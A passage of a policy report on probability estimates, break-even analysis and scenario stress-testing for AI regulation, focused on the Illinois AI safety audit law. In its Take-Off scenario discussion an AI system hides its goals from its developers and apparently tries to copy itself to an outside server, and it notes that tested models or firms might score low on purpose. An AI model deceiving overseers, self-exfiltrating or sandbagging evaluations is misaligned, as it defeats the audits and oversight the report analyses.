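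The essay makes a good case against basing a law on a single extinction estimate. Its case against giving probabilities to scenarios that end in 2030 is weaker. AI being able to do almost all cognitive work by then is a milestone, though a badly defined one. The damage that would follow is much harder to estimate, and leaving the probability out of the analysis doesn't make it easier.

### What GO-Science and RAND recommend

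The Government Office for Science says that estimating the likelihood of its 2026 scenarios is outside the scope of its work. It argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". This is too strong, because by 2028 data should help officials judge whether AI progress is slowing, and they would then have good reason to give more weight to some of the five scenarios.

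The document also expresses likelihood in words. It says that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the frontier. The second judgement seems to count against Open Frontier, the scenario in which freely downloadable models have almost caught up. The document also says that adoption is rapid and extensive "in most futures". A reader can't tell whether this means most of the five scenarios or most of the probability, and an official planning a budget needs to know which.

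Sarma and colleagues are less opposed to forecasts. They think trends in computing power and investment have predictive value, but they advise planners not to spend time debating precise probabilities. They suggest looking instead for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. The report also warns against planning around a future because it seems comfortable and probable, which is a danger once one scenario has been assigned the highest probability.

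A scenario's plausibility is enough to justify a cheap contingency plan, but not a costly law that would take effect immediately. A "plausible" scenario can have a probability anywhere from 2% to 60%, and a licensing system that makes sense at 60% could waste money at 2%.

### Break-even probabilities

An official can often make progress without knowing the probability of take-off, by working out how high it would have to be to change the decision. This break-even probability is the probability at which two policies have the same expected loss.

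In the invented table, triggered licensing loses 5 under slow progress and 15 under continued progress. If the two are equally likely, that averages 10. Immediate licensing loses 30 and 25, an average of 27.5, so the trigger saves 17.5 when there is no take-off. In take-off, triggered licensing loses 55 and immediate licensing loses 40, so the trigger costs 15 more. If p is the probability of take-off, the two policies break even when:

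17.5 × (1 − p) = 15 × p

This gives a break-even probability of p = 17.5 / 32.5, or about 54%, below which triggered licensing has the lower expected loss. If the trigger fires late, its loss in take-off rises to 80, which is 40 more than immediate licensing, and the break-even probability falls to 17.5 / 57.5, or about 30%. Voluntary reporting also averages 10 without take-off but loses 100 with it, so it is worse than the trigger at any probability above zero, even if the trigger is late.

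Now suppose that two officials disagree completely about AI, and one gives take-off a 10% chance while the other gives it 50%. Their expected losses are:

| Chance of take-off | Licensing now | Trigger fires on time | Trigger fires late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.75 | 14.5 | 17 |
| 50% | 33.75 | 32.5 | 45 |

If the trigger works, both officials should choose triggered licensing, even if they disagree about take-off. If it fires late, the first official should still choose triggered licensing, but the second should want licensing now. For the second official, triggered licensing is better only if the chance of a late trigger in take-off is below 10%. They would do better to test the trigger than to try to agree on the speed of AI progress.

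Break-even probabilities depend on assumptions too. If all the remaining probability went to slow progress, the 54% break-even point would rise to 62.5%, and if it all went to continued progress, it would fall to 40%. The official who gives take-off a 50% chance therefore prefers the trigger only if at least a third of the remaining probability goes to slow progress. The calculation also assumes that the policy doesn't affect the chance of take-off, which may be reasonable for a single medium-sized country but less so for the United States. If immediate licensing reduced that chance from 50% to 40%, its expected loss would fall to 32.5, the same as that of a trigger that works.

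The method is least useful where the losses are largest. If immediate licensing saved 1,000 in take-off instead of 15, the break-even probability would fall from 54% to 1.7%. Estimates of 0.38% and 3%, like those from the tournament, would be on opposite sides of that threshold, and officials would again need precision that forecasters cannot provide. If the saving were a million, even a chance of one in 50,000 would justify immediate licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes even the smallest chance that God exists decisive. Officials can use a break-even calculation to see when a decision rests entirely on one huge and uncertain loss, but the calculation doesn't solve the problem.

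### Ranges instead of single numbers

An official can also use a range of probabilities in a break-even calculation. Each policy's expected loss changes in a straight line as the probability changes, so a policy that is better at both ends of the range is better everywhere in between. A range of 10% to 50% is therefore precise enough for the ministry if the trigger works, because triggered licensing has the lower expected loss at both ends. If the trigger fires late, the range is too wide to settle the choice, because it includes the 30% break-even probability.

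To set the ends of the range, Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for an outcome and, separately, how strong it is against. His example is a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. At least one of the six sides has a star, and at most four do. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least 17%, which he calls the Belief, and at most 67%, which he calls the Plausibility. Someone asked for a single probability might reasonably say 33%, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that answer would hide how much they don't know.

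An expert on AI could similarly divide 100% between evidence for take-off, evidence against it and ignorance. Suppose the answers are 10%, 50% and 40%. Belief in take-off is then 10%, and its Plausibility is 50%, which is everything except the evidence against it. Lohn converts these answers into one probability by dividing the evidence for take-off by the total evidence, which here gives 10 / 60, or about 17%. A ministry that heard only "17%" would think it was safely below the 30% break-even probability. With the full answer, it would know that the expert's answers allow a probability as high as 50%.

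The approach may also show what experts disagree about. In one study, a group worried about AI gave extinction a 25% chance and a group of sceptics gave it 0.1%. Lohn shows that the two groups could in theory have the same Belief, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against extinction. He doesn't think they do, because they found different arguments convincing. But nobody had asked them the extra questions, and their probabilities alone can't show whether he is right.

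A range can also be too wide to use. Someone who sees very little evidence either way might give a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, which reflects how little they know but rules out almost no policy. Combining experts' answers can also give very different results depending on what their remaining uncertainty means. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each adds evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the combined figure is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that these numbers may be no more accurate than ordinary probabilities. Asking about the evidence on each side is worthwhile even if the ministry never uses the formulas.

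When the break-even probability lies inside the range, officials need a further rule, and reasonable rules can lead to different choices. In the late-trigger example, with a range of 10% to 50%, a cautious ministry might compare the worst expected losses, which are 33.75 for immediate licensing and 45 for the trigger, and license now. A ministry that compared regrets would narrowly choose the trigger, whose largest regret is 11.25 (if the chance of take-off is 50%), against 11.75 for immediate licensing (if it is 10%). The two ministries agree about the evidence and differ only in their attitude to risk, which ministers should decide rather than forecasters.

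## What experiments and track records say about probabilities

Part of the dispute over probabilities is about facts. Opponents expect officials to trust probabilities too much, and supporters expect officials to plan badly without them. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly with problems from fisheries and military operations, and have measured how accurate people's probabilities are.

### A fishery with and without likelihoods

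Gong and colleagues asked participants to manage an imaginary fishery, balancing economic and environmental goals. A computer dashboard offered 79 policies, 18 of which had a relatively high expected value. The researchers had designed five of those 18 to be robust. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two displays, one built around scenarios and the other around forecasts with likelihoods.

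The likelihoods didn't appear to help the forecast group. Both groups explored the policies in similar ways and were equally good at finding the high-value ones, but the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, said in a talk reported by Maven's Notebook that people in the forecast group were more likely to say they had pictured a single future and planned for it.

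The participants who saw no likelihoods still found good policies, which is some reassurance for planners who publish scenarios without probabilities. The effect could have been small, however, because "significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

In the original project plan, David Krantz and Robert Lempert, who led the work, expected scenarios to help people design better options. Their planned main measure was how often participants discovered an adaptive strategy missing from the initial list. In the published experiment, however, the display affected what people chose but not how they explored. The study therefore offers little support for a ministry that holds a scenario workshop mainly to generate new policy ideas.

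A bigger problem is that the experiment treats choosing a robust policy as success. Suppose a cautious catch limit earns 50 whether fish stocks are healthy or weak, and a generous limit earns 80 if they are healthy and 10 if they are weak. The generous limit has the higher expected value whenever the chance of weak stocks is below 43%. If that chance is 10%, the generous limit earns 73 on average, so a manager who picks the cautious one gives up almost a third of the expected income. All five robust policies in the experiment also had a relatively high expected value, so choosing one meant giving up fairly little, but choosing a robust licensing law for frontier AI might mean giving up much more.

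One display also presented several distinct futures while the other gave likelihoods, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. A third group could have seen the same scenarios with a likelihood attached to each, which is what officials want when they ask GO-Science to add probabilities. The researchers could also have drawn the fishery's future at random, using odds that only they knew, and scored participants on what happened. That would have measured success without defining it in advance as robustness.

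### Giving officials numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses the story to show the danger of vague words.

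US intelligence guidelines have nevertheless favoured words over numbers, partly because many analysts fear that numbers would make their guesses look scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security professionals, mostly US officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 members of the public recruited online.

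In the first experiment, respondents read about risky operations, including a drone strike and a hostage rescue. The researchers randomly gave some of them the odds in words and others the odds in percentages. Respondents then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the operation and their support for waiting for more information. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, the people who saw percentages should have been more willing to act and less interested in waiting.

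The opposite happened, though less clearly among officials than among the public. Percentages lowered the public's support by an average of 0.45 points. Among the 208 officials who rated all three operations, support fell by only 0.10 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other 199 officials saw only one version of the hostage rescue. Percentages lowered their support for it from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11.

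The same version of the rescue produced the only significant drop among the 208 officials, who had seen nine versions of the operations between them. Nine independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 37% of the time, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the second group of officials reacted the same way. Numbers did make officials more cautious about that rescue, but the study doesn't establish that they do so for risky operations in general.

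The wording of the rescue scenario may explain much of the effect. One group read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the compound, that soldiers were "very likely" to get them out alive if they were there, and that harm to civilians was "unlikely". The other group read 65%, 80% and 35% instead. According to an earlier review that the researchers cite, people usually understand those three terms as about 69%, 85% and 16%. By those figures, the rescue had a 59% chance of success in the verbal version and 52% in the numerical version, and the risk to civilians was more than twice as high in the numerical version.

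The people who saw numbers may therefore have been more cautious simply because they read about a worse mission. The other group did see a scale with all seven terms in order, which may have reduced the mismatch. Even if it didn't, the result would still favour numbers, because Kennedy had the same kind of misunderstanding. But it would not mean that numbers make people think more carefully about risk.

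Caution might also be the more dangerous choice in AI policy. In these stories, being cautious meant holding back a military operation, but waiting for more information on a draft frontier AI law leaves the existing rules in place. If officials reacted to AI scenarios as they did to the hostage rescue, adding numbers could make them more willing to postpone a licensing law.

### Asking officials for numbers

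In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some respondents answered in percentages, and others chose from seven terms ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

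Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Their estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 points for the officials who used words. However, the researchers had to translate the words into numbers to score them, and other reasonable translations reduced the gap to 6% or 8%.

Among respondents with better than median scores, results did not differ significantly between words and numbers. The researchers think this suggests training could solve the problem. But they sorted people by the same scores they were trying to explain. If percentages caused some people to do badly, those people would tend to end up in the bottom half, and leaving them out would hide the harm. Testing everyone's ability before the experiment would have avoided this.

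A much larger study found that officials were about as biased with words as with numbers, which makes the choice between the two look less important. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 estimates that 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries made between 2015 and 2023. A ministry that removes percentages from its documents would therefore probably still be overconfident, and its overconfidence would be harder to see.

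The officials were severely overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question, and 96% would have scored better by making all their answers less certain.

This overconfidence could matter a lot for a decision about AI. Statements that officials rated as 80% likely were true 55% of the time. In the invented licensing example, immediate licensing is better than a working trigger once the chance of take-off passes 54%. An official who put that chance at 80% would think immediate licensing was clearly better, but if the same error applied, the chance would be about 55% and the two policies would be almost tied.

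Training helped a little. Friedman randomly chose some officials to read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't read it (lower is better). That is a large gain for an average of two minutes' reading, but the average official who read it still did worse than someone who always says 50%.

Officials were also more prone to believe false statements than to doubt true ones. Statements they rated at 90% were true 33 percentage points less often than that, while those they rated at 10% were true 22 points more often. So a ministry might ask half of its experts for the chance that take-off will happen by 2030, and the other half for the chance that it won't. If the two average answers add up to much more than 100%, the wording is probably influencing the answers.

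These were quick answers to a survey, and officials can do better when they have time and colleagues to check their work. An earlier study of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found them underconfident. The ministry should therefore be wary of estimates taken by a show of hands at the end of a workshop, but it has less reason to dismiss an estimate that a team has worked on for weeks.

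### How precise a probability should be

Friedman and colleagues tested the common objection that nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance in politics. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers, who answered 380 questions about events such as elections and nuclear tests.

The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category and checked how much worse its Brier score became. Two categories are roughly what a reader gets from "we judge that this will happen", and three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. US intelligence agencies have used a scale with seven. The table gives the median increase in error across the questions:

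| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

For most forecasters, sorting forecasts into seven categories lost very little information. A government that dislikes percentages could therefore use seven terms, if it defined each as a range of probabilities and used it consistently. Using only "high", "medium" and "low" would lose information that even untrained people's forecasts contained.

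The losses for superforecasters look very large partly because their errors were so small before rounding. If a superforecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven categories, raises the score to 0.0051, which is 51 times as high but still tiny.

Such a small difference can still change a decision when the possible losses are huge. In the version of the licensing example where immediate licensing saved 1,000 in take-off, the break-even probability was 1.7%. Rounding a 1% forecast to 7% would therefore change the better choice from waiting for the trigger to licensing now.

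Most people's extreme forecasts seem to contain less information than they appear to, though the evidence is mixed. Rounding forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven categories improved the median score for all forecasters by 0.5%, and by 7.5% under another scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes more heavily, but it worsened the average Brier score by 3.4%. Superforecasters clearly lost accuracy when their extreme forecasts were rounded, so an official with a 1% estimate should ask who made it and how accurate that person has been on other unlikely events.

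Forecasters who had an hour of training, worked in teams or answered more questions tended to make more useful fine distinctions between probabilities. Education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting accuracy. This is encouraging for governments, which can train existing staff more easily than replace them.

The tournament and survey results are compatible. The tournament researchers tested whether numbers that people had already given contained useful detail. Many of those people had training and regular practice, while the surveyed officials answered one questionnaire. The larger difficulty is that tournament forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and a forecast three years ahead has to reach more than 14 times as far. Precision that is useful over a few months may therefore not be useful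 for forecasts about AI in 2030.

### The record of AI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few predictions about AI have resolved to show how well calibrated the forecasters are. For long-range questions, the record consists mainly of people revising their forecasts.

Some forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved by decades. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of human labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus, the forecast for general AI went from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. Some individual forecasters have also moved their dates later, as Kokotajlo did in late 2025.

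A forecast date that can move by 13 years in one year is a poor basis for a law that takes effect on a fixed day. But researchers had good reason to revise their forecasts, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

The direction of the changes is more revealing. Good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will revise their forecasts, because their forecasts should already include any change they expect. If dates keep moving earlier, forecasters have probably been too slow to learn from AI progress. Sarma and colleagues find this movement in expert surveys, prediction markets and computer models, and they consider the evidence stronger because the methods are independent. But the methods are only partly independent, because the people behind all three follow the same AI releases and can read one another's predictions, so one big surprise can move every date at once.

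The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as a year of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same kind of AI shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. For example, a survey might ask for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, or for the chance that it happens by 2040. A person's answers to the two questions should be consistent, but often they aren't.

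This affects the date more than the trend. If both surveys used the same questions, the move from 2060 to 2047 could reflect a real change of opinion even though neither date is reliable. Comparing surveys that used different questions is much riskier, because the wording alone could produce a 13-year difference.

Definitions have an even larger effect. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Slow adoption might explain part of this gap, but it seems unlikely that employers would keep people in work that machines do better for 69 years. A labour ministry that used the later date and a security ministry that used the earlier one would be planning for very different timelines on the basis of the same survey.

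These answers were also more than two years old by early 2026, when the survey was still the most recent large one that Sarma and colleagues could cite. An official who quotes its median should give the year of the survey as well as the predicted date.

Short-range forecasts of measurable things have a better, though brief, record. AI 2027 described faster progress in 2025 than occurred, with events moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace by its team's own estimate. Planners can allow for an error of that size far more easily than for one of several decades.

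A forecasting question can have a clear answer but measure the wrong thing. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks are often saturated within two years of release, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Test questions also leak into training data. A forecaster could correctly predict that an AI model will score 90% on a coding test next year, but that score might be weak evidence of whether the model can do a programmer's job. It would be safer to ask about several measures, including tests whose questions developers have never seen.

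### Short questions and whole scenarios

A probability for a whole scenario can be tested only once. In the pilot study cited by the 2026 safety report, AI forecasting experts gave a two-year burst of rapid progress a 20% chance, while superforecasters gave it 8%. If the burst happens, the experts' probability for that outcome will have been 2.5 times the superforecasters', and if it doesn't, the superforecasters' will have been only 1.15 times the experts' (92% against 80%). Neither result would show convincingly which group to trust next time.

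If the two groups always disagreed by this much and one was exactly right, it would take about 40 to 55 independent questions, on average, for the evidence to favour that group by 20 to 1. But questions about AI are rarely independent. If progress is faster than expected, forecasts of coding scores, mathematics scores and company revenue may all be too low. Forty AI questions that resolve in the same year could therefore provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

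Officials can still use short-range questions to update their view of a longer scenario. Suppose an official gives take-off by 2030 a 20% chance and chooses a milestone for the end of 2027, such as AI agents completing a certain kind of research project without help. She puts the chance of reaching the milestone at 80% if take-off is coming by 2030 and 30% if it isn't. Her estimates imply a 40% chance of reaching the milestone overall, which forecasters can compare with their own estimates and later score.

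Her probability of take-off should rise from 20% to 40% if AI reaches the milestone and fall to about 7% if it doesn't. In the licensing example with a late trigger, the break-even probability is 30%, so reaching the milestone would switch her preferred policy from the trigger to immediate licensing. She doesn't need a precise forecast for 2030 to see this, but she should write down beforehand how likely the milestone is with take-off (80%) and without it (30%), so that she can't reinterpret it afterwards.

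Those two numbers are still judgements, and officials tend to be too certain. If she made them less extreme, at 60% and 40%, reaching the milestone would raise her probability of take-off only to 27%, and missing it would lower it to 14%. Both are below 30%, so she would prefer the trigger either way. For the result to affect her choice, she would need a milestone that separates the two futures more clearly.

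## Turning scenarios into rules

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to place safety duties on large AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the first to require independent audits. Its lawmakers had to decide which companies to audit and how often without knowing what AI would look like when the audits began, so the law is well suited to testing against scenarios.

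### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

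Each company must also hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and reports on whether the company has complied and how good its internal controls are. But the auditor doesn't have to test the company's AI models and can't block their release. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, which is less than 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company above the revenue threshold.

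Some of the other duties produce information sooner. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. But the state relies on the company's own account for all of these, and the yearly audit is the main independent check.

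### The law in five futures

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) recommends stress-testing a policy by asking how it would perform in each scenario, what would help or hinder it, and what officials should change today. The illustration below applies those questions to the Illinois law, and its conclusions are this report's own.

The test needs a definition of failure. Here, the law fails if a developer whose model poses a catastrophic risk goes unaudited, or if the audit comes too late or misses the danger.

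| Scenario | Are the important developers covered? | Is a yearly audit fast enough? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Mostly | Yes | Works, but has little to prevent |
| Open Frontier | Many are not | Yes, for those covered | Fails on coverage |
| Augmented Growth | Yes, several large US companies | Probably | Works |
| Transformation Economy | Yes, two US companies | Probably | Works, but does nothing about job losses |
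| Take-Off | Perhaps not fully | No | Fails on speed and detection |

In Open Frontier, many companies compete at the frontier and prices stay low, so a developer could release a very capable model while earning less than $500 million. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the Act's civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. Businesses in this scenario also prefer models that need less computing power, and some of these could fall below the 10²⁶ line and not be covered by the law at all. One strength of the revenue line is that it counts the whole corporate group, so an electronics manufacturer would be covered even if its AI laboratory earned nothing.

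Lowering the line would solve only part of the problem. Much of the harm in Open Frontier comes from criminals who download a model and remove its safeguards. Even if an auditor found that the developer had done everything it promised, the developer couldn't recall the model. Illinois would need other measures, such as helping hospitals and power companies defend their networks.

Take-Off is harder to fix. The first audits are due in 2028 and AI systems outperform experts from 2029, so a developer might have had only one audit by then. The leading system also hides its goals from the people who built it. Illinois counts some deception of this kind as a critical safety incident. But the 72 hours begin only when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so they never begin if the deception works.

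GO-Science suggests testing plans against shocks as well as scenarios. In one of its example shocks, safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses. An Illinois auditor could then correctly report that a company had followed its framework, even though the framework did not cover the danger.

The law could also fail to cover some of the most dangerous work. In Take-Off, the leading US companies have merged into a public–private partnership, and the Illinois General Assembly excluded lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

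The Act's protection for whistleblowers might do more good in this scenario than its audits. A leaked memo suggests that the AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server, and managers dismiss the concerns. Illinois bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report such dangers to the state, and staff can report them at any time of the year.

The law has some weaknesses even in the scenarios where it works. In Transformation Economy, two companies hold nearly the whole market. Illinois bans auditors from having a financial stake in a developer and bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor with only two possible clients would still be reluctant to offend either. The state could assign auditors instead. In Slow Burn, a market correction hits the industry in 2028, and a developer whose revenue fell below $500 million would escape the next audit even if people were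 still using its models. Illinois could keep requiring audits until the company withdrew those models.

### How low a line and how short an interval

The five scenarios suggest lowering the revenue line and shortening the audit interval, but not by how much. A simulation could help with that.

Suppose that in one simulated future, ten developers can build a dangerous model. Their annual revenues, in millions of dollars, are 5,000, 2,000, 900, 450, 300, 150, 80, 40, 20 and 5. The current revenue threshold covers the first three. To audit at least eight, Illinois would have to lower the threshold to just under $40 million.

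Now suppose that better algorithms let five of the ten train their models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Those five would fall below the compute threshold, so lowering the revenue threshold could never cover more than the other five. An analyst who varied both revenues and training efficiency over thousands of runs could find out when lowering the revenue threshold helps and when it has no effect unless the compute threshold changes too.

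The analyst would also have to count the cost. If an audit costs $1 million (an invented figure), it takes 0.2% of revenue from a company whose revenue is at the present line, but 2.5% from one earning $40 million. Sarma and colleagues warn that compliance costs can favour rich incumbents over start-ups. In Slow Burn, a lower line would impose those costs for very little benefit. A cheaper, simpler audit for small developers might be a reasonable compromise.

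The right interval between audits depends on how fast AI improves. GO-Science cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete with about a 50% success rate rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. Elsewhere, the same document uses the older doubling time of about seven months. If the doubling time were four months, AI would be able to do tasks eight times as long by the next yearly audit.

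The audit also takes time. Suppose an auditor needs three months to turn an inspection into a report. The company then has 30 days to publish it. Just before the next year's report comes out, the latest public findings would describe the company as it was about 16 months earlier.

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 16 months | Longest interval that limits growth to fourfold |
|---|---|---|
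| 7 months | 4.9-fold | 10 months |
| 4 months | 16-fold | 4 months |
| 3 months | 40-fold | 2 months |

With a four-month doubling time, for example, task length quadruples in eight months. Writing and publishing the report takes four of those months, so audits must be no more than four months apart. If Illinois wanted to limit growth to twofold, no interval would be short enough, because task length would double while the company waited for the report and published it. The state would have to speed up the audits or keep auditors inside the company permanently.

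The fourfold limit is invented. Lawmakers would have to choose their own, because an AI system that can do tasks four times as long isn't necessarily four times as dangerous.

### Rules that change course

Audits every two months might be necessary in Take-Off, but they would waste a lot of money in Slow Burn. An adaptive rule lets the government act now without choosing between the two scenarios. The government watches a few named indicators and changes the rule when one of them reaches a trigger. Illinois could start with yearly audits, switch to quarterly ones if AI passed a certain test, and switch back if progress stalled.

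The Act has only a weak version of this. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report that includes any amendments it recommends. The legislature would still have to pass them, which could take longer than the interval the agency wanted to shorten.

The EU's approach combines scheduled reviews with checks triggered by events. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories run quick tests of a model at trigger points that they define themselves, for example by the computing power used in training or the number of people with access. They also reassess their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have good reason to think it is no longer adequate. In each reassessment, they must consider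 how they expect to develop and use their models over the following 12 months, so that they can deal with some dangers before they arise.

A near miss could be a reason for an early reassessment, but Illinois would often not hear about one. Of its four types of critical safety incident, two require a death or an injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, deception by a model, can count before anyone has been hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. To use incidents as a trigger for reassessment, Illinois would need a broader definition.

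### Testing two triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking plans that assume slow progress if, for example, AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own or AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. But a government might be tempted to build these concrete triggers into a safety law.

Officials can check a trigger against scenarios in the same way as a law, by asking in which futures it would fire:

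| Scenario | Security score | Multiweek software projects | Over half of AI research automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 4 | Probably not | Unclear |
| Open Frontier | 2 | Probably not | Unclear |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | Yes | Probably |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | Yes | Probably |
| Take-Off | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The software trigger would fire in Augmented Growth, the safest of the five scenarios, and probably not in Open Frontier, where rogue AI systems cause outages and criminals launch frequent attacks. This is because the trigger measures what AI can do, while safety also depends on who has the AI and how well they control it. That makes it a sensible trigger for more frequent audits, a precaution that imposes little burden, but a poor one for a much more burdensome measure such as a ban. Before taking such a measure, a government could require a second condition, such as a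 failed security test.

Outside evaluators can test software projects, but doing so is expensive. To measure how long skilled people take to complete 20 two-week projects, with three people trying each one, an evaluator would have to pay for 120 weeks of work.

Outsiders would find it much harder to measure how far AI has automated research. Sarma and colleagues think the leading AI companies are best placed to do it, but may not want to share the results because of competition and the risk of regulation. The companies would also need to agree on what "50% of research" means. Suppose researchers used to spend 60% of their time writing code and the rest choosing and interpreting experiments. If AI now writes all the code, it has automated 60% of the old working week, but none of the decisions about what to study. Two companies using AI in the same way could therefore disagree, with one reporting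 that it had passed the trigger and the other that it was still far below it.

AI companies have usually had reasons to make their scores look high. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, and how OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems. But if a law required quarterly audits after a high score, a company might try to score low by testing its model with poor tools or too little time. Keeping the test questions secret prevents a company from training on the answers, but not from doing badly on purpose. Evaluators would need to run the tests themselves with the best available tools, and could compare the results with what the company tells its customers.

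**Is there time to act?** If two weeks of work is 80 hours, the 12-hour tasks AI could do in February 2026 were 2.7 doublings short of the software trigger. AI would reach the trigger in about September 2027 if the doubling time is seven months, January 2027 if it is four, and October 2026 if it is three. All three dates fall before the first Illinois audits, so the state couldn't use this trigger to tighten the audits later. The dates assume that AI only has to succeed half the time, and it would reach a trigger that required 90% reliability later.

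A government can instead work backwards from the danger. Suppose it thinks serious danger begins when AI can do month-long projects, or about 160 hours of work, and it needs a year to bring stricter rules into force. If the length of the projects AI can do doubles every seven months, the government should set the trigger at 49 hours. If it doubles every four months, the trigger should be 20 hours. If it doubles every three months, the trigger should be 10 hours, which AI had already passed by February 2026.

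Most of that year is probably time for drafting and passing the rules. If the legislature passes them in advance and companies need only three months to comply, the trigger for a four-month doubling time can rise from 20 hours to 95. The government can then wait much longer before it brings the rules into force, which gives it more time to find out whether they are needed. The months saved matter because, in the invented licensing example, a late trigger was enough to make immediate licensing the better choice for an official who gave take-off a 50% chance.

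Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires", thresholds that automatically trigger a response. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and many other remarkable milestones without a dramatic change in policy. They also argue that thresholds are hard to choose in advance, that people will dispute their meaning, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

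The last of these is a strong argument against automatic bans. The history of ignored milestones is less convincing, because it mostly shows what happens when nobody has committed to a response, and it could equally support binding triggers. A government could compromise with a trigger that forces officials to make a decision but leaves them discretion over the outcome. Once the trigger fired, the stricter rule would take effect after, say, 60 days unless a minister published reasons for stopping it.

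Different policies should have different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what AI systems can do, even before companies release them, and tie help for workers to visible changes in jobs and wages. But a government can't build a retraining system in the month that unemployment jumps, so it would have to set up the system and reserve the money beforehand, and use the trigger only to decide when to start spending.

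### Likelihood in official documents

Developers who sign the EU code have to write scenarios and also estimate likelihoods, a step GO-Science chose not to take. The code requires "appropriate" scenarios for every systemic risk that a developer identifies, but doesn't specify how many (Samwald and colleagues). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers use these scenarios to work out how each risk might unfold after release, then assess its probability and severity. The code also accepts qualitative estimates, so a developer can write "unlikely" instead of a percentage. Regulators should at least ask each developer to define such terms, given the trouble that "a fair chance" caused before the Bay of Pigs.

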